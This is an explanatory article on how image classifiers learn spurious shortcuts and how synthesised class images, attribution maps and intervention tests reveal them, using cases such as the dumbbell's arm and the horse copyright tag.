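# Spurious associations in image classifiers found through synthesised class images and attribution maps

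## How a classifier comes to rely on the wrong cue, and two ways to look for it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cow", "ship" or "dumbbell". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs rather than from a written description of each class. A classifier can therefore reach high accuracy by using properties of the photographs that no person would count as part of the object. One network associated dumbbells with the arms that lift them, and one horse classifier relied on a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

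A cue is any property of an image that a classifier can use, whether or not it belongs to the object. A spurious association, or shortcut, is a link in the training images between a class and a cue that is not part of what makes something a member of that class. Researchers have two families of methods for finding shortcuts. They can synthesise an image that the classifier scores highly for a class and see what appears in it. Or they can compute an attribution map for a real photograph, which is a heatmap that gives each pixel a share of the credit for the classifier's output.

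### Training, class scores and shortcuts

A neural network for images consists of layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer below, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one number for each class, called the class score or logit and written S_c(x) for class c and image x. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

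The Google blog post *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) described training as running millions of examples through the network and gradually adjusting its parameters until it gives the right classifications. To make each adjustment, the computer calculates a gradient, the set of derivatives that show how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The backpropagation algorithm finds all these derivatives in one backward pass through the layers.

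A network with three input pixels and two hidden neurons is small enough to work out by hand. In this example, neuron A computes 3x₁ + x₂ − x₃ and neuron B computes 0.5x₁ + 3x₃, both with a ReLU and no bias, and the class score is half of A plus half of B. An image with pixel values (2, 3, 1) gives A = 8, B = 4 and a class score of 6.

A classifier can learn to rely on any cue that lowers its error on the training photographs, because nothing in the training procedure requires it to use the object itself. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a network trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore separate them equally well by shape, by the number of white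 pixels (the moons were smaller) or by location. It learned to use location, so it did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

The usual accuracy test could not have detected this. Developers normally split one collection of photographs at random into a training set and a test set, so both contain the same regularities. Suppose that 95 of every 100 cow photographs show grass, and only 5 of every 100 photographs of other animals do. A classifier that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass is right 95% of the time on the training set and about as often on the test set. A classifier that recognised actual cows with 95% accuracy would get the same score. Collecting more photographs in the same way does not solve the problem, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large datasets still contain many opportunities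 for shortcuts.

They recommend testing on images that differ systematically from the training images, which is called out-of-distribution testing. The standard example is a cow on a beach. Such a test reveals reliance on a cue only if it breaks the link between that cue and the class. Randomising the size of the stars and moons would expose a classifier that counts white pixels, but not one that relies on location. Somebody would have to think of varying location too, or happen to vary it by luck. Inspecting the trained classifier is attractive because it might suggest which cues to test.

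A cue is a shortcut only relative to what people intended the network to learn; grass behind cows is a natural regularity. Which shortcut a network picks up depends on its design as well as on the data. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, and note that a convolutional one, the type used in most of the work on photographs, could not have taken the location shortcut.

### Synthesising an image for a class

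Synthesis turns the training procedure around. During training the images stay fixed and the weights change. To synthesise a class image, a researcher freezes the weights and changes the image, looking for

x* = argmax over x of [ S_c(x) − λ R(x) ]

Here x* is the synthesised class image, the x that maximises the expression in brackets. Maximising the score S_c(x) moves the image towards whatever the classifier treats as evidence for class c. The penalty R(x) is large for images that do not look like natural images, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the score.

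The search starts from random noise. Backpropagation gives the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel. The program then moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the objective, and repeats the process until the image settles. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to a network for ImageNet, a collection with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They began from an all-zero image instead of noise, and added the average training image to the result. They maximised the raw score rather than the softmax probability, since the probability of one class can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall. When they tried maximising the probability, the pictures were visually weak.

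Mordvintsev and colleagues report that the method gives poor results without the penalty. A network responds strongly to many patterns that would never appear in a photograph, and an unconstrained search finds them. For R(x), Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of the squared pixel values, which keeps any pixel from becoming extreme. Mordvintsev and colleagues required statistics like those of natural images, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) lists Gaussian blur and pixel clipping as other options, but says that class images remain too abstract and noisy for a person to infer much from them. A stronger prior makes the image more legible, but part of what the viewer recognises may then come from the prior rather than the classifier.

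In the three-pixel network, with the squared penalty and λ = 0.25, a search that starts at (2, 3, 1) ends at (3.5, 1, 2). Those values are twice the derivatives of the score and contain nothing from the starting image. But a search that starts at (1, 0, −1), where neuron B is inactive, ends at (3, 1, −1), so the third pixel is dark instead of bright. Both results are local peaks, since no small step improves on either. Simonyan and colleagues likewise claim only that their image is locally optimal. A single synthesised image may therefore miss some of the cues that raise the score.

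The same procedure works for any neuron inside the network, and the wider practice goes by the name of feature visualisation.

### Dividing the score among the pixels

Attribution starts from a given photograph. The simplest version, the plain gradient, also comes from Simonyan and colleagues. It computes the derivative of S_c with respect to each pixel and displays its absolute value. A large value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. For the image (2, 3, 1) in the small network, the derivatives are 1.75, 0.5 and 1.

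The gradient describes the effect of a change and ignores how much of a feature the photograph contains. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments. Every dollar in one returns 1.05 and every dollar in the other returns 10, so the gradient is larger for the second. But if an investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, 105,000 of the final 115,000 comes from the first. Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value measures this kind of contribution, and the method is called gradient times input. In the small network it yields 3.5, 1.5 and 1, so the second pixel now ranks above the third because it is brighter.

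A further trouble is that a score can level off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although x is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along a straight path from a baseline image x′, usually a black one, to the photograph x:

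IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness. However, the map also depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, the factor in front of the integral is zero for every black pixel, so a black cue gets zero attribution no matter how much the classifier depends on it.

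Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is the method of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It treats the class score as a quantity, the relevance, to hand down from the output to the pixels. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed to its sum, and each lower neuron adds up what it receives. Write a_i for the output of lower neuron i, w_ij for its weight into upper neuron j, z_ij = a_i w_ij for its contribution, and z_j for the total input of j, bias included. The epsilon rule is

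r_i = Σ_j [ z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) ] × r_j

where r stands for relevance and ε is a small positive number. In the small network, A starts with a relevance of 4 and B with 2, which is what each adds to the score of 6. With ε at zero the division runs as follows.

| Pixel (value) | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Relevance from A | Relevance from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2) | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
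| 2 (3) | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 (1) | −1 | 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The third pixel counts against the class through A and for it through B, and the map shows only the sum of the two contributions. The total relevance is still 6. Bach and colleagues define LRP by this conservation of the total, although under the rule above the biases and ε each absorb some of it.

ε prevents division by a number close to zero. Suppose the contributions to A were 6, 3 and −8.9, which sum to 0.1, and A still held a relevance of 4. Without ε, the pixels would receive 240, 120 and −356. With ε = 0.9, they receive 24, 12 and −35.6, so they receive only 0.4 of the original 4 in total. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) treats the value of ε as somewhat arbitrary and a possible source of noise. A larger ε damps the neurons with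 small sums and smooths the result, as in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which sets it to 0.1. Extremely large relevances are mainly a danger with functions such as the sigmoid, whose output is well above zero when its input is zero. A ReLU neuron with an input of 0.1 outputs only 0.1, so it seldom has much relevance to distribute.

The totals in the table equal those of gradient times input, as expected from *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which proved that LRP reduces to gradient times input in networks with piecewise linear functions as ε goes to zero. Ancona and colleagues derived the same result for ReLU networks from a common formula. So when the two methods highlight the same patch of a photograph, a researcher should count this as one piece of evidence. The equivalence covers only the epsilon rule, which is one of a family of LRP rules. *Unmasking Clever Hans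 Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) lists several others and applies different ones to different models and layers.

### Checking a cue and finding one

Synthesis shows what would raise a network's score for a class as a whole. It requires the network but no photographs, which helps when the training data are unavailable. Attribution shows which parts of a single photograph mattered. A map can mark only what the photograph contains, so if one training photograph in five carries a cue, the maps of the other four cannot show it. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combined the two approaches by attaching a synthesised picture to each internal neuron, which let them trace how a detector for floppy ears raised the probability of "Labrador retriever".

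An attribution map also doesn't show which property of the highlighted region the network used. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that rely on texture and largely ignore shape, so they classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. A heatmap that covers an ordinary cat looks equally reassuring whether the network used the animal's outline or its fur.

Neither kind of picture is enough to show whether the classifier relies on a cue. An intervention test checks this directly by adding or removing the cue, keeping the rest of the image fixed and measuring how the output changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with the horse tag, cutting it out of horse photographs and pasting it onto a car. Occlusion automates the test by sliding a grey patch across the photograph and recording the score at each position.

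In the small network, setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 3.5 and setting the second to zero lowers it by 1.5, as in the table. Setting both to zero lowers it by 4.5 rather than 5, because neuron A then outputs zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the attribution methods they compared can predict the effect of removing every possible group of pixels unless the model behaves linearly. They also found that the result of occlusion depends on the size of the grey patch, and that the main subject stands out only with larger patches. Sundararajan and colleagues add that an altered image may be unlike anything in the training set, and the score can drop for that reason alone. Replacing the cue with something natural, such as plain grass where the tag was, gives better evidence than covering it with a grey square.

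Intervention tests let researchers count two kinds of error. A miss occurs when the classifier relies on a cue that the method, or the person using it, does not reveal. A false alarm occurs when the method points to a cue the classifier does not rely on. Looking at the pictures alone is a poor way to detect either error. Ancona and colleagues warn that people tend to prefer maps that match their own expectations. A method that always highlighted the object would satisfy its users but miss every shortcut in the background.

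How often people miss a cue depends heavily on what they know beforehand. Someone who already suspects a cue can test it directly by intervention and hardly needs a heatmap. Without that suspicion, a person may overlook the cue even when the heatmap marks it correctly. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of their dataset by hand and missed a network's use of the padding at the borders of aeroplane photographs. They found this only after using a program to sort the heatmaps into clusters. Experiments that tell participants which cue to look for measure the easier task of checking for a suspected cue.

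## Cases from synthesised images: dumbbells with arms and others

### The weightlifter in the dumbbell pictures

The dumbbell case comes from a 2015 blog post by Mordvintsev and colleagues. They wanted to check whether a network had learned what matters about an object and learned to ignore the rest. In their example, a fork needs a handle and two to four tines, but its size, colour and orientation don't matter. They tested this by synthesising an image for a class from random noise, with a penalty for statistics unlike those of natural images.

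The post shows four pictures that this procedure produced for the dumbbell class of one of the three researchers' own networks. The pictures contain dumbbells, but the researchers remark that none seems complete without a muscular weightlifter to lift it. They guess at the cause: "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it." They conclude that the network had not fully learned what is essential to a dumbbell, and they suggest using visualisation to correct such mistakes in training.

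The post's only evidence is the pictures. The researchers do not say how many training photographs include an arm or how many classes they inspected, and they report no test on dumbbells without an arm. They print eight more class images without pointing out a stray object in any of them, but a few chosen pictures cannot show how often the method finds a shortcut.

It is also unclear whether the program maximised the class score or the probability. If it maximised the probability, an arm could appear merely because it lowers the score of another class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) warn in *Feature Visualization* that maximising the probability often works by making other classes less likely.

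### Three readings of the arm

The arm could appear in the synthesised image whether the network relies on it heavily or hardly at all. At worst, the network would often fail to recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor. But suppose a clear dumbbell adds 10 to the class score, an arm adds 0.5, and the nearest rival class scores 6. A search for the highest score will draw both, because the arm raises the score from 10 to 10.5. The dumbbell alone would still beat the rival class by 4, so the network would hardly need the arm.

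The arm could also be a by-product of the way the program makes the picture, possibly of its prior, the preference for natural-looking images. A preference for correlated neighbouring pixels makes an image smoother but contains no information about arms. The 2015 prior may have been richer, since Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say the work explored Gaussian mixture models, a simple kind of statistical model, as priors for class images. Even so, it is hard to see how such a model could produce a whole forearm.

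Features that several classes share are a more likely source. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. If a neuron responded to both forearms and dumbbell handles, the search could activate it by producing a forearm, even if arms and dumbbells had never appeared together in the training photographs.

An intervention test could distinguish between these readings. The experimenter would replace the arm with plausible background in photographs of people holding dumbbells, leaving the dumbbell untouched, and add an arm to photographs of dumbbells on a rack. As a control, the experimenter would make an edit of the same size elsewhere in each photograph, because any edit can change the score a little.

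| Reading | Erasing the arm | Adding an arm to a bare dumbbell |
|---|---|---|
| The answers depend on the arm | The score falls and many photographs change class | The score rises clearly, and some missed dumbbells become correct |
| The network uses the arm but hardly needs it | The score falls slightly and the class stays the same | The score rises slightly |
| The arm is a by-product of the prior | No more change than in the control | No more change than in the control |

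An arm may also raise the dumbbell score by exciting a feature that other objects share. If a table leg of the same size and colour raises the score as much, the network is responding to a shape that arms happen to have. Counting the arms in the training photographs would then show whether the network could have learned the link from them.

A limited search found nobody who has run this test on the dumbbell class. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, came closest with a method called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. They collected 30 pictures of each of several concepts, including arms, from an image search engine. For each concept they trained a linear classifier to separate the network's internal activations on those pictures from its activations on comparison pictures. The direction at right angles to the dividing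 boundary, v, then stands for "more like an arm" inside the network. The method computes how the class score changes when the activations of a dumbbell photograph move a tiny step in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activations of one layer on photograph x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the class score. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's photographs for which S(x) is positive. Any set of pictures yields a direction, which may be meaningless, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training many times, typically 500, and kept only concepts whose TCAV score differed reliably from 0.5.

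Arms were more important to the dumbbell class than the other concepts tested, and the TCAV paper presents this as quantitative confirmation of the 2015 pictures. TCAV uses real photographs rather than synthesised images, so the result is evidence against the prior as the source of the arm. But the TCAV score counts only the sign of each derivative, so an arm worth 0.5 points and an arm worth 5 points could get the same score. The result therefore cannot show whether the network needs the arm. Thirty search results for arms may also share bare skin or a gym setting, and the direction v would then partly represent those.

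### Whether optimisation isolates causes

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that synthesising images by optimisation separates the things that cause a network's behaviour from those that merely correlate with the causes. The photographs in a dataset with the highest class scores contain both. If most dumbbell photographs show someone holding the dumbbell, arms will be common among the top-scoring ones whether or not the network uses arms. Optimisation that starts from noise should add an arm only if the arm raises the objective, so an arm in the synthesised image is evidence that the network uses arms.

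For the dumbbell, this argument favours the readings in which the arm really raises the score, but it does not show by how much, as the example with 10 and 0.5 points illustrates. It also applies in full only to a search without a prior, which produces an image full of high-frequency noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe the available priors as a spectrum. With weak priors, the image is free of misleading correlations but has less to do with how the network behaves on real photographs. Strong priors give realistic images, which people find easiest to read, but can bring the misleading correlations back, so the argument is weakest for these images.

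Their own examples show that a single optimised image can mislead even about one neuron. Optimising one image for a neuron produced eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. They concluded that the neuron responded mostly to fur texture, and real photographs broadly confirmed this. One photograph that activated the neuron showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

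The same procedure would be informative for the dumbbell class. If some of the varied images scored highly without an arm, the arm would be only one of several ways to raise the score. The four pictures in the 2015 post are not enough to determine this, because four searches without a term for variety may all end in the same kind of image. However, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that the variety term can itself cause unrelated things, such as eyes, to appear.

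If optimised images isolate what causes a neuron to activate, people who have seen them should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph will change its activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, participants chose which of two covered patches would change a neuron's activation more. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

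### Pasting the suspicious object into photographs

In *Activation Atlas*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) went on from synthesised pictures to tests on photographs. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet, and recorded the activations at one random position in each photograph. They then laid the activations out on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the activations, synthesised a picture from the average, and estimated how much the cell's activations contribute to the score of each class.

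To compare two classes, the researchers arranged the pictures along an axis by how strongly each one favoured one class over the other. A picture near one end suggests a cue that separates the classes. The researchers could then find an object that resembled the picture, paste it into a photograph and see whether the classifier's answer changed.

The researchers compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver" and found a round, shiny, metallic object on the scuba side. The network's activations for that object contributed most strongly to a different class, "steam locomotive". The researchers pasted a similar object into a snorkel photograph and concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks.

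In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side resembled the red stitching on a baseball. The researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top prediction changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the top prediction became "baseball".

Noodles appeared on the wok side of the comparison between "frying pan" and "wok". When the researchers added a picture of noodles to a photograph of a frying pan, the score for the original class fell less than it had with the other patches. They attribute the weaker effect to the noodle pictures being closer to the middle of the axis.

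Only the noodles look like a shortcut as defined here. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles, although, like the 2015 post, they give no count. The baseball, the most striking of the three results, works because the network has a detector that responds both to red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. This explains the error without requiring any photograph of a shark with a baseball. A shared feature of this kind could also explain the dumbbell's arm. A synthesised picture can therefore correctly identify something that raises the score without revealing a link in the training photographs.

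Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches, including these three, on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the classifier's answer to the intended class in about 40% of the photographs, and in about half when they chose the most effective corner and size for each photograph. A patch might succeed merely by covering the original object, so they also compared each one with a patch of random noise.

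These rates do not measure how often a suspicious picture correctly indicates a spurious association, because the researchers chose the ten patches. They also warn that some class comparisons reveal no such patch, that some pictures on the map have little or no effect, and that they tested only one model. A patch that leaves the answer unchanged is not necessarily a false alarm, since it may raise the intended class's score, but not enough to overtake the original class. A fairer estimate would test every suspicious picture on the map and record how much each changes the score.

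The atlas also makes it more plausible that an arm raises the dumbbell score. Very few ImageNet classes are specifically about people, but people appear in many of the photographs, and one region of the atlas consists of pictures of people. The activations there contribute to classes for things that people use, such as "hammer" and "flute", so a network of this type can evidently treat a human figure as evidence for a tool.

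### Class images from diffusion models

The 2015 pictures are distorted, and it takes some effort to see the weightlifter. Later researchers used diffusion models to get realistic images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) connected classifiers to Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model.

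Their search leaves the pixels alone and changes the inputs of the diffusion model. These inputs are the starting noise z_T, the numerical encoding C_t of the prompt at each step t, and the encoding ∅_t of an empty prompt, which the model uses for comparison. They chose a version of the cleaning procedure with no randomness after the start, so the same inputs always give the same picture. Backpropagation can then pass derivatives from the classifier back through every cleaning step. The search solves

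max over z_T, C_t, ∅_t of −L( D( z₀(z_T, C_t, ∅_t) ) )

where z₀ is the finished picture in compressed form, D converts it into pixels, and L is a loss that the researcher chooses. For a class image, L would be the negative of the class score. Augustin and colleagues used other losses as well, including one that makes two classifiers disagree as much as possible about a class. They reason that disagreement leads the search away from typical examples and towards unexpected failures.

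One of the pairs consisted of an ordinary ImageNet classifier and CLIP, which compares a picture with the name of each class and picks the best match. The search started from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. It found waffles that CLIP classified as a waffle iron, stone bridges classified as a steel arch bridge, and a spoon on a wooden table classified as a wooden spoon. Augustin and colleagues then looked for similar real images in LAION-5B, a large collection of pictures from the web, and CLIP made the same mistakes on those. It also labelled 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation photographs as steel arch bridges. The errors are therefore not limited to generated pictures. However, the researchers attribute them mainly to the wording of the class names, so they are systematic errors rather than shortcuts learned from the training photographs.

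Their experiments with backgrounds more closely resemble the dumbbell problem. They took a real photograph of an animal, kept the animal almost fixed and searched for changes to the background that would raise or lower the activation of one neuron that earlier researchers had labelled as spurious. For fiddler crabs, raising the activation made the sand more prominent and lowering it removed the sand. For prairie chickens, dry grass changed in the same way. In both cases, the classifier's confidence in the right animal changed greatly.

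Another experiment started from images of a fireboat and an alligator and increased the activation of a combination of neurons linked to the great white shark. The surface of the water changed, and the classifier labelled the images "great white shark" although the boat and the alligator were still plainly visible. This is nearly an intervention test, and it gives stronger evidence of a shortcut than the dumbbell pictures. The main weakness is that the diffusion model, rather than the experimenter, determines exactly what changes in the background. The experiments confirm cues already found in earlier studies, including one by the same researchers, so they don't show how often the method discovers new cues.

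Augustin and colleagues checked eight neurons by measuring what share of each neuron's heatmap fell outside the animal in the altered photographs. The share was between 0.77 and 0.86 for the four neurons that the earlier work had labelled spurious, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the four it had labelled as belonging to the object. They point out that the method raises these shares, because it keeps the animal fixed and can excite the neuron only by changing the background.

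A diffusion model can introduce an arm. Stable Diffusion learned from captioned images, and if most of the dumbbells in them were in somebody's hand, the prompt "a photograph of a dumbbell" would tend to produce a hand before the classifier had any influence. The search would be unlikely to remove the hand unless it lowered the score. Augustin and colleagues describe a related failure with the Clumber spaniel. Stable Diffusion did not associate the word "Clumber" with a dog, so the edited image used as the starting point showed a human, and the search never produced the right animal. They also acknowledge the opposite risk, that the search may miss a weakness that only shows up in images Stable Diffusion cannot generate.

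A simple control is to generate a picture from the same prompt and starting noise without the classifier. Two searches can start from that picture, one raising the dumbbell score and the other lowering it. If the arm is equally prominent in all three pictures, it probably comes from the diffusion model. If the arm grows as the score rises and disappears as it falls, the classifier is responsible for at least part of it. Augustin and colleagues print the unguided picture beside the guided one for several of their classifier comparisons, so readers can make the first half of this check.

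More recent systems search for words to use in an image generator's prompt. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to fill the gaps in a sentence, passes the sentence to Stable Diffusion and adjusts the choice of words until the resulting images strongly activate the class. A second model then uses captions of those images to write a report on the classifier's likely biases. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses no derivatives. It needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it can examine a commercial service whose owner keeps the network secret. One language model proposes changes to the prompt after each result, and another rewrites it. Both teams tested their systems on datasets with known spurious correlations, such as Waterbirds, in which a bird's species is correlated with a land or water background.

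Words are easier to read than a distorted picture, but they bring back the difficulty of separating features that occur together, which optimisation was meant to remove. UNBOX collects words from every prompt whose image scores above a threshold. If "a muscular man lifting a dumbbell" passes, "muscular" can enter the list even if the dumbbell alone produced the score. DEXTER partly guards against this by judging a word by its average result over all the attempts that used it, so a single lucky image counts for less. But a word that always occurs beside "dumbbell" would still get a good average. One could test whether the word contributes to the score by deleting it, generating new images from several random starts and comparing the scores, provided that the feature it describes, such as an arm, disappears from the new images.

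## The horse classifier that read a copyright tag

Nobody seems to have edited photographs to test whether the network can recognise a dumbbell without an arm, but researchers did make such edits for the horse classifier and its copyright tag. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first reported the horse case. It used LRP, which the same group had introduced earlier that year, to compare an older kind of image classifier with a deep neural network. Bach later published under the name Lapuschkin, and the 2019 paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues tests the same two classifiers further.

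### Two classifiers with almost the same score on horses

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years as a benchmark for comparing classifiers. It has 20 classes, including horse, boat, aeroplane and sofa. One photograph can contain objects of several classes, so a classifier gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each class. The usual measure is average precision. In outline, the tester ranks all the test photographs by their horse score, highest first. For each photograph that contains a horse, the tester calculates what share of the photographs up to and including that one contain a horse, then averages these shares. If the only two horse photographs ranked first and third, the shares would be 1 and 2/3, and the average precision would be 83%.

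The older classifier uses Fisher vectors. It turns the photograph grey and computes tens of thousands of local descriptors, each a list of numbers that summarises the edges in a small patch. A statistical model, fitted beforehand to the training photographs, supplies 256 typical patches. The program records how the photograph's descriptors deviate on average from each typical patch, and the resulting list of numbers is the Fisher vector. It does this for eight areas, namely the whole photograph, three strips and four quarters, and joins the results into one list of about 330,000 numbers. The score for a class is then a weighted sum:

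f(x) = b + Σ_d w_d φ_d(x)

Here φ_d(x) is the d-th number in the list after rescaling, w_d is its learned weight for the class, and b is a constant. Since each quarter of the photograph has its own weights, the classifier can learn that a pattern counts towards "horse" only when it appears at the bottom left.

Because the score is a weighted sum, LRP can give each number in the list its own term, w_d φ_d(x), plus an equal share of b. It then passes this relevance down to the descriptors with the epsilon rule and spreads each descriptor's relevance evenly over the pixels the descriptor covers. This last step makes the maps coarser than those of a neural network.

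The deep network had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. They tested both classifiers on the 2007 test photographs.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
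| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The Fisher vector classifier scored 12 points below the other classifier on average, but only about one point below it on horses. Anyone who looked only at the horse scores would have concluded that the two recognised horses equally well.

### Removing the tag and adding it

For one photograph of a horse and rider, the deep network's map marked both. The Fisher vector classifier's map put almost all the relevance in the bottom left corner, where the photograph had a small copyright tag. Bach and colleagues also averaged the maps of a random sample of horse photographs, and the same corner stood out. They went through the collection and found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse photographs. The tagged photographs came from a single online library of horse pictures.

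The researchers then erased the tag from a horse photograph that the Fisher vector classifier had recognised, and the classifier no longer detected a horse. The deep network's output hardly changed. They also added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it detected one after the edit. For these edits, the researchers report whether the answer changed but not how much the score changed. The car picture may already have been close to the threshold, because a meadow is itself a plausible cue for a horse.

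These edits involve only a few pictures. A broader comparison in the 2019 paper splits the horse photographs in the test set into those with and without a tag, and measures recall, the share of horses that a classifier detects. The Fisher vector classifier's recall was considerably higher on the tagged photographs, while the deep network's was about the same on both. The comparison doesn't add or remove tags, so other features that photographs from one library may share could contribute to the difference. But if the tagged photographs merely showed horses more clearly, the deep network should have done better on them too.

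Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the classifier relied mainly on the tag, but this can only be true of the tagged photographs. A classifier that used only the tag could rank one fifth of the horse photographs at the top but would order the rest by chance, so its average precision would be far below 80%. The actual classifier must have used other cues for most of the horse photographs. Many of the untagged ones come from show-jumping events, and the maps suggest that the classifier used the hurdles.

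On this evidence, the deep network did not rely on the tag. The researchers do not report its output for the car with the tag, which would have been a more sensitive test because a clearly visible horse can hide a small contribution from a tag. They attribute the difference between the two classifiers partly to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, which gave it features for horse-like animals through classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel". They also attribute it to the way the Fisher vector classifier divides the photograph into areas, which makes a cue with a fixed position easy to learn. But the two classifiers learned from different editions of PASCAL VOC, and the researchers give the share of tagged horses only for the 2007 edition. If tags were rarer in the 2012 photographs, the network would have had less reason to learn the cue.

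The 2019 paper compares the Fisher vector classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that people believed could do arithmetic. According to *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, the horse was responding to tiny signals from its handler and audience. It answered correctly as long as those signals were available, as the classifier did when the tag was there. Beran (2012) complains in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* that too many animal studies still pass peer review without proper controls for such cues.

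### Sorting the heatmaps by machine

Someone has to look at a heatmap to notice a tag in the corner, and few people will look at thousands of heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each group.

The program first computes an LRP map for every test photograph of a class. It shrinks each map to a 20 by 20 grid by summing the relevance within each cell. This makes photographs of different shapes comparable and speeds up the later steps. Grids of 5, 10 and 50 cells a side gave similar results.

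Next, the program links each map to the few other maps most similar to it. For n maps, it uses about log(n) neighbours, which is around six for 300 maps. The links form a table W, in which w_ij is 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. From this, the program calculates

L = D − W

where D is a table with the number of links of each map on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. L is called the graph Laplacian, and its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise the table, reveal how the maps group together. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them.

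Suppose six maps form two groups of three, and each map is linked to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. If a single link joins the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Strictly speaking there is now only one group, but the second eigenvalue is still close to zero, and the large jump after it, called the eigengap, indicates two weakly connected groups. Real maps seldom form completely separate groups, so SpRAy uses eigengaps to identify groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues use a rescaled version of L so that they can compare classes with different numbers of photographs.

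The method then uses the eigenvectors of L to assign each map to a cluster. An optional last step plots the maps in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. A person looks at examples from each cluster and decides what they have in common.

When the researchers ranked the 20 classes by their second eigenvalue, "horse" had the lowest value for the Fisher vector classifier, so its maps were the most clearly divided. They found four clusters:

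- a horse with a rider
- a tag in an upright photograph
- hurdles and other equipment for riding
- a tag in a wide photograph

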